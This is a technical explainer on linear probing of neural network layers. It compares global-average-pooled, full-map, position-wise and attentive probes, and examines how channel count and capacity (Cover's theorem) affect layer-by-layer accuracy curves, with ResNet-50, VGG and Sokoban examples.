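These networks learned to work without the spatial arrangement. When Fan and colleagues shuffled the feature maps in the last 30% of a normally trained VGG-16's layers only during testing, accuracy fell to 23.49%. That figure doesn't estimate how much accuracy a pooled probe would lose either, because shuffling a map doesn't change its mean. The retrained networks show that spatial arrangement in late layers is unnecessary if training can compensate for its loss. A probe on a frozen network can't change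 the features it receives, so pooling may reduce its accuracy more than shuffling reduced theirs.

Early layers have other disadvantages too. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built BagNets, variants of ResNet-50 whose receptive fields are limited to small patches. A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each patch, applies a linear classifier to them and averages the results over the image. Since both steps are linear, averaging the features first would give the same answer. A BagNet is therefore a network trained together with a pooled linear probe. Averaging discards the positions of the patches, so, as Brendel and Bethge point out, five unconnected wheels would count as more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would.

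A BagNet's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.6% of ImageNet images with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, and for 80.5% with 17 × 17 patches. The receptive field after ResNet-50's third block is 35 × 35 pixels, slightly larger than the larger patches, yet Alain and Bengio's pooled probe there got only 12% of images right. The comparison is loose because their probe had only one guess, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The BagNet results show that pooled features can work well despite small receptive fields and the loss of spatial arrangement. But the third block has fewer channels and less computation behind it than the top of a BagNet, and ordinary training doesn't optimize its features to be linearly readable.

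*Deep Models, Shallow Alignment* (2026) found a similar dependence on depth in vision transformers. The task was to identify which picture a person was viewing from EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). At an early layer of one model, accuracy was 47.4% with equal weights on all positions and 78.1% with learned weights. Averaging only the central quarter of the image also helped in early layers, by 15.6% in that model and 9.0% in another, but the advantage shrank with depth until it disappeared. Part of this gain may be specific to brain recordings, because people tend to look at the centre of a picture.

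### Measuring the cost with grids

Repeating the measurement with grids of 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and 4 × 4 cells shows how much of a rise comes from pooling. Suppose GAP, the 1 × 1 case, gives 20% at an early layer and 70% at a late one, while the 4 × 4 grid gives 35% and 71%. The rise shrinks from 50 points to 36, so about 14 points of the original rise arise because GAP discards coarse spatial arrangement at the early layer. Pooling may account for more than this, because each cell of a 4 × 4 grid on a 56 × 56 map still averages 196 positions. A full-map probe is the limiting case, with one cell per position.

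Finer grids also give the probe more inputs. In ResNet-50, a 4 × 4 grid raises the count from 256 to 4,096 in the first stage and from 2,048 to 32,768 in the last. If the cells are equal in size, the global average is the mean of the cell averages, so the best probe on the finer grid can't have a higher loss than the best GAP probe. A clear drop in test accuracy on the finer grid therefore points to overfitting or poor regularisation. Reducing every grid's features to the same number, for example with principal component analysis fitted on the training images, helps separate the value of position from the value of extra inputs.

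ResNet-50's last maps are 7 × 7, so they don't divide evenly into two or four cells a side. Software usually makes the cells overlap, which breaks the relation between the grids. Using 256 × 256 pixel images gives maps of 64, 32, 16 and 8 positions a side, all divisible by four. The 1 × 1 measurement then has to use the same image size.

Yang and Ramanan tried grids of up to 3 × 3 cells on AlexNet. Finer grids sometimes helped classifiers that used a single layer, but gave essentially no improvement to those that combined several. They suggested that neighbouring layers might already supply the finer detail, or that the larger feature sets needed more training data. An accuracy curve uses one layer at a time, so the single-layer result applies, and it supports checking the grids at every depth.

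### Reading classes from Gram matrices

A Gram matrix ignores position but keeps track of which channels respond together. For channels *i* and *j*, with *F* the activation at position *k*,

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

Suppose one channel responds once to a horizontal edge and another responds once to a vertical edge, each with a value of 1. The entry for the pair is 1 if the responses are at the same position, as they might be at a corner, and 0 otherwise. GAP gives the same two means in both cases.

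In *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) generated textures by changing the pixels of random noise until its Gram matrices matched those of a source image. The textures keep the source's local structure but scatter its overall arrangement, and matching deeper layers as well preserves larger regions. Matching only the channel means of five layers (1,024 numbers) also produced textures they found interesting, so the same technique can give a rough picture of what GAP preserves.

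To test how much information about objects these matrices contain, Gatys and colleagues computed them at different layers of VGG-19 for the ImageNet training images and fitted a linear softmax classifier at each layer. Accuracy rose with depth. At the last pooling layer, the classifier's top five guesses included the correct class for 87.7% of validation images, compared with 88.6% for the full network. At that depth, a linear classifier can therefore identify objects almost as well as the full network without using the global arrangement of the feature maps.

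Brendel and Bethge then tested a network of the original kind, VGG-16, on pictures scrambled with this texture method. It scored 90.1% on clean images and 79.4% on scrambled ones, which people found much harder to recognise. The texture method doesn't work well for ResNets, so the finding may not apply to them.

A Gram matrix gives the probe many more inputs than GAP does. VGG-19's first layer has 64 channels and 2,080 distinct Gram entries, and its last has 512 channels and 131,328 entries. The number of inputs grows about 63-fold between those layers, compared with eightfold for GAP, so the rise that Gatys and colleagues found is even harder to attribute to depth alone.

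The commutation argument also changes for Gram matrices. After a 1 × 1 convolution with weights *A* and no biases, the new Gram matrix is *AGA*ᵀ, a linear function of the old one, so a linear probe gains nothing. A 3 × 3 convolution adds products of activations at neighbouring positions, which the old matrix doesn't contain, so a Gram probe can improve even before a rectifier is applied.

Liu, Shen and van den Hengel, in *Cross-Convolutional-Layer Pooling for Image Recognition*, multiplied the channels of one layer by those of the next. In photographs of birds, some of the later layer's maps were active mainly around the head or claws, so each product with one of these maps summarised the earlier layer's features near one body part. This can produce good features for classification, but they combine two layers, so they can't be assigned to a single point on a plot of accuracy by layer.

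### Position that survives averaging

GAP ignores where the values sit in a map, but the values themselves can depend on where an object is in the picture. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, placed small photographs in one cell of an otherwise black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell. The network's last convolution had one channel per cell, and GAP turned each channel directly into a score. A second network randomly shuffled the pooled values before a final linear layer, so that layer couldn't tell which channel each value came from. With zero padding, the accuracies were:

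| Grid | Chance | GAP | GAP with shuffled channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 11.1% | 100% | 78.8% |
| 5 × 5 | 4.0% | 100% | 37.8% |
| 7 × 7 | 2.0% | 100% | 21.4% |

The network learned to represent location through which channels respond. The shuffled network still did far better than chance, so the pooled values also contain some information about location that doesn't depend on their order.

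Padding can cause this. The added zeros create an artificial edge around a bright photograph, and filters can respond to it. A later channel can combine that response with an object's features and become active only when the object is near, say, the left border. The channel's mean then reveals the object's location. Gatys and colleagues noticed a hint of this when a yellow box in the bottom left of a source image reappeared towards the bottom left of the generated textures. Some of VGG-19's feature maps were active only along the image's edges. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) found that a VGG-16 without zero padding revealed much less about position, and Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, concluded that position encoding depends on padding.

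The grid experiment can't isolate the effect of zero padding, because accuracy was also 100% when the padding mirrored the map or repeated its outermost values. Its network was also trained specifically to report location, so the result shows that pooled features can contain location information, but an ordinary classifier's may contain less. A supplementary test in the same study froze a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and fitted only a 1 × 1 convolution followed by GAP. Because these two steps commute, this is equivalent to probing the pooled features for location, and the probe recovered it. But each input was a single picture on a black background, and position may be harder to recover from a cluttered photograph.

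Small shifts can even change the class a network predicts. In the same study, an ordinary ResNet-18 predicted the same ImageNet class in 89.5% of cases when the image moved by up to eight pixels. Padding may not be the only cause, since a shift also changes which pixels a strided filter is applied to.

This matters for an accuracy curve when location is correlated with class, for example if most boats are near the bottom of the frame and most birds are near the top. A pooled probe could then score well partly by using location. Fitting a second pooled probe to predict location at each layer would show where that information is available. To find out whether the class probe benefits from it, a researcher can test that probe on images in which every class appears equally often in every part of the frame.

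## Comparison with linear probes on unpooled activations

A full-map probe gives every position in every feature map its own weight, so it can use the spatial arrangement that global average pooling (GAP) discards. It can still do worse on held-out images than a pooled probe of the same layer.

### A pooled probe is a full-map probe with equal weights

Let *w* be the weight that a pooled probe gives to channel *c* for class *k*. Writing out the average in the probe's score for that class gives

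$$s_k = b_k + \sum_c w_{kc}\left(\frac{1}{rs}\sum_{i,j} a_c(i,j)\right) = b_k + \sum_c\sum_{i,j}\frac{w_{kc}}{rs}\,a_c(i,j)$$

The right-hand side is a full-map probe that gives channel *c* the same weight, *w*/(*rs*), at every position. *Eigenspace Restructuring* (2021), a theoretical study of convolutional networks, likewise describes GAP as a readout in which all positions share one weight, whereas a flattened map gives each position its own.

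Every pooled probe is equivalent to a full-map probe that gives each channel the same weight at every position. Most full-map probes have weights that vary by position, so they have no pooled equivalent. Without regularisation, the best full-map probe can't have a higher training loss than the best pooled probe. Standardising the inputs doesn't change this, because the weights can undo the rescaling.

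This nesting doesn't hold for max pooling. Take a map with two positions and the three activation patterns (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Their maxima are 2, 2 and 1, so a probe on the maximum can separate the first two patterns from the third. A full-map probe can't, because (1, 1) lies halfway between the other two, so its score is always the average of theirs. But a full-map probe can separate (2, 0) from (0, 2), which a probe on the maximum can't. Neither probe can represent everything the other can, so a max-pooled probe may fit the training data better or worse than a full-map probe. The same holds for the other nonlinear operators, such as the generalised mean with *p* = 3.

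The nesting comes at a price in parameters. For ResNet-50, the numbers of weights per class are:

| Stage | Map size | Pooled probe | Full-map probe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 56 × 56 | 256 | 802,816 | 3,136 |
| Second | 28 × 28 | 512 | 401,408 | 784 |
| Third | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 200,704 | 196 |
| Fourth | 7 × 7 | 2,048 | 100,352 | 49 |

*Wise-SrNet* (2021) calculates that even on the smallest unpooled maps, a classifier for 100 classes needs about 10 million weights. A pooled probe needs 204,800. With depth, the number of inputs grows for the pooled probe but shrinks for the full-map probe. If the full-map probe's accuracy also rises with depth, a growing number of inputs can't be the reason.

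### Why the probe with fewer weights can win

Suppose one channel in a 7 × 7 map detects wheels, and the training set has 980 photographs with one wheel each, spread evenly over the 49 positions. A pooled probe estimates one weight for this channel from all 980 photographs, while a full-map probe estimates 49 weights from about 20 photographs each, which makes them much noisier. If no training photograph had a wheel in the top left corner, the full-map probe would have no data for estimating the weight there, but the pooled probe would still use the weight estimated from the other positions.

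Equal weighting assumes that a feature means the same thing wherever it appears. When this is roughly true, the probe needs much less training data. *Network In Network* (2013) made a similar argument when it proposed GAP to replace the large fully connected layers at the end of a network. Averaging has no parameters to overfit and makes the output less sensitive to shifts of the image.

With 10,000 training images and 802,816 inputs, a full-map probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random, so its training accuracy can't be used to judge the layer. Alain and Bengio gave this overfitting as a second reason, besides storage, for reducing the number of features.

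Reduced overfitting may not fully explain why GAP works well inside trained networks. *Blurs Behave Like Ensembles* (2021) compared a ResNet-50 ending in GAP with one ending in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small fully connected network. On photographs in 100 classes, the MLP version had a higher loss on the test images (1.029 against 0.822), but also a slightly higher loss on the training images (0.0071 against 0.0061), whereas a classifier that overfits would normally have the lower training loss. The paper attributes the difference to averaging making the network easier to optimise. Easier optimisation matters less for linear probes on a frozen network, because their loss is convex and a full-map probe that trains to the end has to at least match the pooled probe's training loss.

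Regularisation can still distort the comparison, so the two probes need separate values of λ. Splitting one weight into 3,136 equal parts divides its sum of squares by 3,136, so on unscaled features the same λ penalises the full-map version of a pooled probe far less than the pooled probe itself.

### Matching the probe to the property

A pooled probe suits properties of the whole image, such as whether it shows a kitchen or how much of it is grass. It also takes little enough compute for very large surveys. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou et al., 2026) reports more than 144,000 linear-probe evaluations on vision and language models, all using activations averaged over positions.

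A linear probe needs the full feature map to detect spatial layout. Suppose one channel is 1 at the position of a circle and 0 elsewhere, and another does the same for a square. The average of each channel stays the same wherever the shapes are, so a probe on pooled features can't detect whether the circle is to the right of the square. A probe on the full map can weight the circle channel by the column number and the square channel by minus the column number. Its score is then the circle's column minus the square's, which is positive exactly when the circle is further right.

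A full-map probe can't distinguish some layouts either. To classify whether the circle and square are in the same row, it can only add a score for the circle's row to a score for the square's row. With two rows, the scores for the two "same row" cases add up to the same total as the scores for the two "different row" cases, so no threshold can have both "same row" cases above it and both "different row" cases below it. If a full-map probe fails, that therefore doesn't show that the layer lacks information about layout.

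For a local property, such as which object occupies a certain spot, the natural choice is a position-wise probe. It applies one set of weights to the channel values at each position and gives a separate answer there:

$$p(i,j) = \mathrm{softmax}(W a(i,j) + b)$$

A position-wise probe has as few weights as a pooled probe, and averaging its scores over the image would give a pooled probe's scores, as with BagNets. However, it needs a label for every position, while a pooled probe learns from one label per image.

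### Probing a Sokoban player square by square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used position-wise probes to test whether a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban plans ahead. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had three recurrent convolutional layers, each with 32 channels and an 8 × 8 map, so every square of the board had a matching position in every layer.

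The probes predicted two properties of each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the researchers read the correct ones from the rest of the finished game. A 1 × 1 probe used the 32 channel values at the square itself and had 160 weights. A 3 × 3 probe also used the eight surrounding positions and had 1,440 weights. A pooled probe could not have made these predictions, since it could at best estimate how many squares the player would enter from the left, not which ones.

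Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 106,600 moves from 3,000 games and tested them on 25,700 moves from 1,000 others. The player never returns to most squares, so a probe could score about 80% accuracy by always answering "never". They therefore used the F1 score, which combines, for each class, the share of the probe's predictions that are correct and the share of actual cases that it finds. The table gives F1 scores for the 1 × 1 probes on the player's own movements, next to a baseline probe that read the board instead of the network's activations. The last row is the unweighted average of the scores for the five classes.

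| Class | Board only | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Up | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Down | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Left | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Right | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

A linear probe can therefore easily read the network's future moves from its activations at single positions, but it gets almost no useful information from the board alone. Bush and colleagues found that 3 × 3 probes did only slightly better than single-position probes on the network's activations, and concluded that each position holds the plan for its own square. That conclusion fits the third layer better than the first. For the class "up", the larger probe raised the F1 score from 0.84 to 0.87 in layer 3, but from 0.76 to 0.86 in layer 1. The first layer seems to store some of its information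 about a square at neighbouring positions.

Researchers can also use position-wise probes to test whether the network uses the information the probes find. A probe's weights for each answer form a vector of 32 numbers. Bush and colleagues added these vectors to the network's activations at chosen squares. In puzzles where the player could take a short or a long path, they added the vector for "never" along the short path and a direction vector at the start of the long one. In layer 3, this made the player solve the puzzle by the long path in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for vectors from untrained probes. The corresponding rates for redirecting a box were 80.6% and 4.1%.

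### What attention and hidden layers add

A position-wise probe needs labels for every position, which photographs rarely have. An attentive probe learns where to look from image labels alone. In its simplest form, it compares the activations *x* at each position with a learned vector *q*, called a query, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(x_i \cdot q), \qquad z = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$$

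A linear classifier then reads *z*. If all the weights were equal, *z* would be the ordinary average.

Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, built a task that averaging handles badly. Each image has one small target, a circle or triangle in red, yellow or purple, among 10 to 50 other shapes. Some of those share the target's colour and others its shape, but only the target has both. The probe classifies the target by colour and shape, which gives six classes. For a stricter test, the researchers swapped the target's colour or shape with another object's, which left the overall mix of colours and shapes unchanged. They counted a success only if the probe was right on both the original and the altered image, which would happen 2.8% of the time by guessing.

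The experiment used a frozen SigLIP, a vision transformer that represents an image with activations at 729 positions. A linear classifier on the average of the activations over all positions was 99.8% accurate when the target appeared alone, but only 2.8% accurate on the paired test. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network raised accuracy on the paired test only to 3.5%. One learned query followed by a linear classifier reached 94.1%, and averaging over only the target's positions reached 99.3%. The activations therefore contained the information, but averaging them over all positions made it unreadable for both classifiers.

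Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failure to dilution. If changing the target affects nine of the 729 positions, the average moves by only 1/81 of the typical change at those nine, and every other object in the scene also moves it. On single images with 40 or more other shapes, the linear probe applied to the average still got 40.4% right, compared with 16.7% expected from guessing. It seems to have used how common each colour and shape was in the scene, since its accuracy varied with the mix of surrounding shapes. The mix changed the accuracy of the small neural network applied to the average by up to 28 percentage points.

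Most photographs in ImageNet have a much larger subject, and there the benefit depends on how the network was trained. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* tested a ResNet-50 trained on unlabelled images with BYOL. An attentive probe on its last layer scored 75.1%, against 74.3% for a linear probe. On a transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of images, a linear probe on GAP features scored 66.7%, an attentive probe with one query scored 71.7%, and one with twelve queries and an extra linear map scored 75.1%. The ResNet-50 is therefore well ahead of the transformer when both are measured with linear probes, but about equal to it with attentive probes.

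Part of such gains can come from easier fitting. In the same experiments, adding a trainable linear map between GAP and the classifier raised accuracy from 66.7% to 68.0%. Two consecutive linear maps can't express anything that one can't, so the extra 1.3 points must come from a difference in training.

Results on sound recordings also separate the effect of nonlinearity from that of access to positions. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* (2025) probed frozen networks trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings. Linear probes and MLPs both did poorly on averaged features, while attentive probes on the whole feature map did notably better.

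A powerful enough probe could even perform the rest of the network's computation itself. For example, a probe with the same architecture as the remaining layers could learn to copy them. It could then match the network's accuracy from any depth, and the accuracy curve would be flat.

Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2019) came close to this in practice in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*. They trained five-layer convolutional networks one layer at a time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained each new layer together with a temporary classifier, then froze the layer before adding the next. The temporary classifier was linear in some networks and had one or two hidden layers in others. They then averaged every layer's features to a 2 × 2 grid and measured them with a linear probe and with small convolutional networks of one or two hidden layers.

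The small networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images from the first or second layer onwards, so their training accuracy barely differed between layers. Only their test accuracy still rose with depth. Such readouts can classify some images well even without a trained network underneath. Belilovsky and colleagues report that a convolutional network with a single hidden layer reaches 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 directly from the pixels, but only 12.3% on ImageNet.

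In their results, linear accuracy rose with depth in all the networks, even those whose temporary classifiers had hidden layers and so didn't directly reward it. Networks with linear temporary classifiers improved fastest in the early layers but levelled off at a lower accuracy than the others, whose layers were also better inputs for the small convolutional probes. A layer with low linear accuracy may therefore still provide good input to the layers after it.

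### Running both probes and reading the gap

Comparing the pooled and full-map probes directly mixes two effects, because the full-map probe gains from spatial arrangement but loses from having more weights to estimate. A third probe, trained on shuffled maps, can separate them. Shuffling puts each image's positions in a separate random order, the same for all channels. This leaves the pooled features unchanged and makes all positions statistically alike. Since the loss is convex, unequal weights across positions then can't beat equal ones on average, so the best possible probe on shuffled maps is the pooled probe. Any shortfall from the pooled probe on held-out images comes from estimating the extra weights.

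The procedure at each layer is:

1. Average the maps over a 7 × 7 grid if the full maps are too large to store. On ResNet-50 with images of 224 × 224 pixels, the cells divide every stage evenly, and the first stage has 12,544 inputs instead of 802,816. The equal-weights argument still holds, but the probe misses any arrangement within a cell.
2. Fit the pooled probe, the full-map probe and the shuffled full-map probe on the same training images, choosing λ for each on the validation images.
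3. Refit the pooled and full-map probes with λ close to zero and compare their training losses. If the full-map loss is higher, that probe hasn't finished training.
4. Score the three tuned probes from step 2 on the test images, with paired intervals for the differences.
5. Repeat with half of the training images.

Suppose that at an early layer the pooled probe scores 30%, the full-map probe 34% and the shuffled probe 22%. Spatial arrangement then adds about 12 points of accuracy and the extra weights remove about 8, so the full-map probe beats the pooled probe by only 4. With fewer training images, the extra weights might lower accuracy by 12 points, and the pooled and full-map probes would tie even though the arrangement is just as informative. Step 5 helps to detect this, because the loss from the extra weights should shrink as the training set grows.

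Part of the full-map probe's advantage may come from where objects tend to appear in the frame, which it can use far more directly than a pooled probe can. Testing the full-map probe on images shifted by a quarter of their width or height would reveal this, because the shift changes the objects' positions but keeps their relative arrangement.

The gap between full-map and pooled accuracy often narrows with depth. If it narrows because pooled accuracy rises, later channels have come to respond to arrangements that earlier layers represented only through position. The gap can also narrow because full-map accuracy falls, which means the arrangement has become harder for a linear probe to decode or has disappeared.

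When both probes fail, the property may still be present in a small part of the image whose position varies, as in the task with coloured shapes. A position-wise probe can check this if labels exist for each position, and an attentive probe can if they don't. Either probe should also be run on the raw pixels. In the Sokoban study, the 3 × 3 baseline reached an F1 score of 0.33 for "up" from the board alone, where the 1 × 1 baseline scored zero, so the larger probe was computing part of the answer itself.

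## Separating the effect of depth from channel count and architecture

A probe on pooled features from the last stage of ResNet-50 has 2,048 inputs, eight times as many as a probe on the first stage. The extra inputs alone could make the last stage score higher, even if its individual features were no better. Some of the rise in accuracy with depth could also come from the architecture, because stacked convolutions and rectifiers can make classes easier to separate even when their weights are random. An accuracy curve alone doesn't separate these effects from what the network has learned.

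### How extra channels can raise accuracy

In the earlier example of an edge between two pixels, a probe using only the left-minus-right channel gets three of the four cases right, missing the edge with the white pixel on the right. Adding the right-minus-left channel, a mirror image of the first, lets the probe get all four right without making the layer any deeper.

The extra channel helps because the rectifier acts on each channel separately. Without a rectifier, the extra channel would only be the first channel with its sign reversed. *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear map that loses no information leaves the paper's measure of linear separability unchanged, however many outputs the map has. A probe would gain nothing if a layer turned 256 pooled features into 2,048 weighted sums of them.

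Wei and colleagues also show how a rectifier can use the width. Their construction adds channels in pairs with opposite signs, which cancel before the rectifier but add up to an absolute value after it, as the two edge channels do. A wider layer has room for more of these pairs. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result, that a layer is more likely to increase linear separability in a larger network.

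*An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011) also concluded from experiments that simple factors such as the number of features may matter more for performance than the learning algorithm or the depth of the model.

### Cover's counting theorem

There are 2ᵖ ways to label *p* images with two classes. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, studied how many of these labellings a classifier with a given number of adjustable weights can reproduce without error. For a linear classifier with *N* weights, the number is

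$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}$$

The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that every set of *N* or fewer points is linearly independent. A probe's constant term counts as the weight on an extra feature that always equals 1, so a probe with 256 features has *N* = 257.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one image at a time. For some of the separable labellings of the first *p* images, a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new image. Moving that boundary slightly to one side or the other gives the new image either label, so each of these labellings produces two. For every other separable labelling, the new image can have only one label. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one weight, so there are *C*(*p*, *N* − 1) labellings that count twice, and

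$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1)$$

Applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum above. For four points in a plane, no three of them on a line, *N* is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the four points are the four possible pairs of pixels, the two missing labellings are "edge" and its opposite.

Divided by 2ᵖ, the formula gives the probability of at most *N* − 1 heads in *p* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. As *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains, the separable fraction is 1 up to *N* points, exactly one half at 2*N*, and approaches 0 beyond that. Cover called 2*N* the separating capacity. For 1,000 images with random labels and the channel counts of ResNet-50, the formula gives:

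| Pooled features | Capacity in images | Share of labellings of 1,000 images that are separable |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 514 | less than 1 in 10⁵⁵ |
| 512 | 1,026 | 79% |
| 1,024 | 2,050 | 100% |
| 2,048 | 4,098 | 100% |

Plotting the training accuracy of probes fitted to these 1,000 images would therefore produce a rising curve from random labels. Even an ordinary least-squares fit would get about 72% of the labels right with 256 features, and all of them right with 2,048.

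Real channels are less independent than the theorem assumes. According to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020), if all the points lie in a subspace, the theorem applies with the dimension of that subspace. If 2,048 channels were all weighted sums of the same 256 quantities, their capacity would be about 514 images, as for 256 channels. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) argues that general position usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, and derives bounds for that case. The upper bound is Cover's count for the dimension that the points span, and the lower bound is his count for dimension *k*, where *k* is the largest number such that every set of *k* points is linearly independent. The channel count is therefore only an upper limit on the number of dimensions that matter. Pooled features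 of photographs rarely satisfy an exact linear relation, but they may vary little in many directions, and a regularised probe can make little use of those directions.

Real labels aren't random either, since similar images tend to share a class. 37steps' *curse of dimensionality* objects that Cover's count treats all labellings as equally probable, and it calls such theories almost useless for pattern recognition. The objection is fair if the aim is to predict a probe's accuracy, but the theorem still shows when perfect training accuracy is uninformative.

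Random labels give chance accuracy on held-out images at any width, so memorisation alone can't raise a curve of test accuracy, but it can lower one. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, called a new point's label ambiguous if some boundaries that fit the training labels put the point in one class and others put it in the other. If the points are in general position and the labels are random, the share of separable labellings that leave a new point ambiguous is *C*(*p*, *N* − 1)/*C*(*p*, *N*). With *p* = 1,000 training images, this is about 34% for *N* = 256 features and 100% for *N* = 2,048. Cover's analysis leaves out the clustering of images by class and training methods that place the boundary midway between the classes, both of which help real probes. Even so, with few training images, extra channels may lower a late layer's accuracy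 by making overfitting easier.

This kind of overfitting should matter little on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, more than 300 times the two-class capacity of 2,048 features. If more channels raise the ResNet-50 curve, they do so by giving the probe more useful features to combine.

### How much of the ResNet-50 curve coincides with more channels

Alain and Bengio's errors for ResNet-50 fall by 0.63 between the first block and the last, from 0.94 to 0.31. The channel count changes at only three of the 15 steps between blocks, so the fall divides into parts with a constant number of features and parts without:

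| Blocks | Pooled features | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 256 | 0.06 |
| 3 to 4 | 256 to 512 | 0.01 |
| 4 to 7 | 512 | 0.11 |
| 7 to 8 | 512 to 1,024 | −0.01 |
| 8 to 13 | 1,024 | 0.26 |
| 13 to 14 | 1,024 to 2,048 | 0.10 |
| 14 to 16 | 2,048 | 0.10 |

The error falls by a total of 0.53 within stages and 0.10 across the three changes of stage. The changes in error at the first two stage changes cancel out, so the net fall of 0.10 comes from the step to 2,048 channels. That is the largest fall at any step in the network, but two steps within stages come close, at 0.08 each. On average, the error falls by 0.033 at a step where the channels double and by 0.044 at a step where they don't.

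84% of the fall occurred where the number of inputs was constant, so growth in that number can't directly explain it. The feature maps also stayed the same size within each stage, so GAP averaged over the same number of positions throughout a stage.

Channel count could still have an indirect effect. When a stage begins with twice as many channels, the network may need several blocks to fill them with useful features, so the benefit of the extra width would appear as a fall in error within the stage. The average fall per step within a stage is 0.03 in the first, 0.04 in the second, and 0.05 in the third and fourth. Blocks in wider stages improve the probe more, but they are also deeper, and the errors don't separate the effect of width from that of depth. Equal falls in error also may not represent equal progress. In the first stage, accuracy doubles from 6% to 12%, but the error falls by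 only 0.06.

The step to 2,048 channels adds a block, doubles the channels and halves the resolution in each direction, all at once. To find out how much of the 0.10 comes from the channels, a researcher has to change the number of inputs without changing the layer.

### Giving every layer the same number of features

The usual way to make layers of different sizes comparable is to shrink the larger ones, because padding a smaller layer with weighted sums of its own features doesn't help a probe. There are several ways to shrink a layer, and each favours some layers over others.

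**Random channel subsets.** The simplest method is to draw, say, 256 channels at random from each layer, fit a probe to them, repeat for 20 or more draws, and average the test accuracies. Averaging reduces the noise from the choice of channels, but the method remains biased against wide layers with specialised channels. If only one channel out of 2,048 responds to stripes, an average of one draw in eight includes it. A layer whose channels largely duplicate each other loses much less. A large spread in accuracy between draws suggests that a few channels carry much of the class information.

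This bias makes a positive result more convincing. If 64 random channels from a late layer give higher accuracy than all 256 channels from an early one, channel count can't explain the late layer's advantage. If they give lower accuracy, the result is harder to interpret, because the random draws may have left out some of the late layer's best features. Plotting accuracy against subset size for every layer shows both cases and takes little compute, because the probes are small.

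Alain and Bengio used a version of this method for unpooled activations on Inception v3. They gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen values from its layer, which was about a quarter of the values in one layer (about 4,000) and about 0.2% of those in another (426,320). They acknowledged that this gave some layers an unfair advantage and that there was no simple fair solution. They considered the layers roughly comparable because 13 of the 17 probes drew from more than 100,000 values, and 11 of those from more than 200,000.

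Linear separability still rose almost steadily with depth in Inception v3 when the probes used the same number of inputs from every layer. This is stronger evidence than the ResNet-50 curve that channel count doesn't explain the rise, but it doesn't isolate the quality of the features. Each input was the value at one position in one feature map. Receptive fields are small in early layers, so a value there may describe only a patch of sky, and sampling probably hurt those layers more. The probes also used one fixed set of values per layer, so their errors don't show how much another draw would have changed the result.

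**Random projection.** Instead of dropping channels, a researcher can multiply each vector of pooled features by a random matrix with 256 rows, so that each new feature is a random mixture of all the channels. The probe can then use only weight vectors that are combinations of the matrix's rows. On average, these can reproduce one eighth of the squared length of any given weight vector on 2,048 channels, the same share as a random subset of 256 channels. This share barely changes from one random projection to another, but it can vary widely between subsets. If the best weight vector relies on a single channel, a subset preserves either all of it or none.

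Random projection thus gives steadier results than random subsets, but it also shrinks the larger layers more. Mixing channels can also obscure a weak but useful one behind stronger ones. Alain and Bengio doubted that a learned projection was practical, because the projection matrix can take up more storage than the probe. Storage isn't a problem for pooled features, because the matrix for 2,048 channels has about 524,000 entries, compared with about 206 million in the matrix for the unpooled maps of ResNet-50's first stage.

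Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the training images vary most, as in Montavon and colleagues' kernel method. It usually loses less than a random projection of the same size, but it doesn't use the labels. In an early layer, much of the variation may come from brightness or contrast, so PCA may drop a direction that separates two classes because the images vary too little along it. In a late layer of a trained network, much of the variation is between classes, so the leading directions are likely to be useful. PCA therefore tends to favour late layers when it reduces all layers by a similar factor. If the common size is 256, however, ResNet-50's first stage keeps all its directions and only the later stages lose any.

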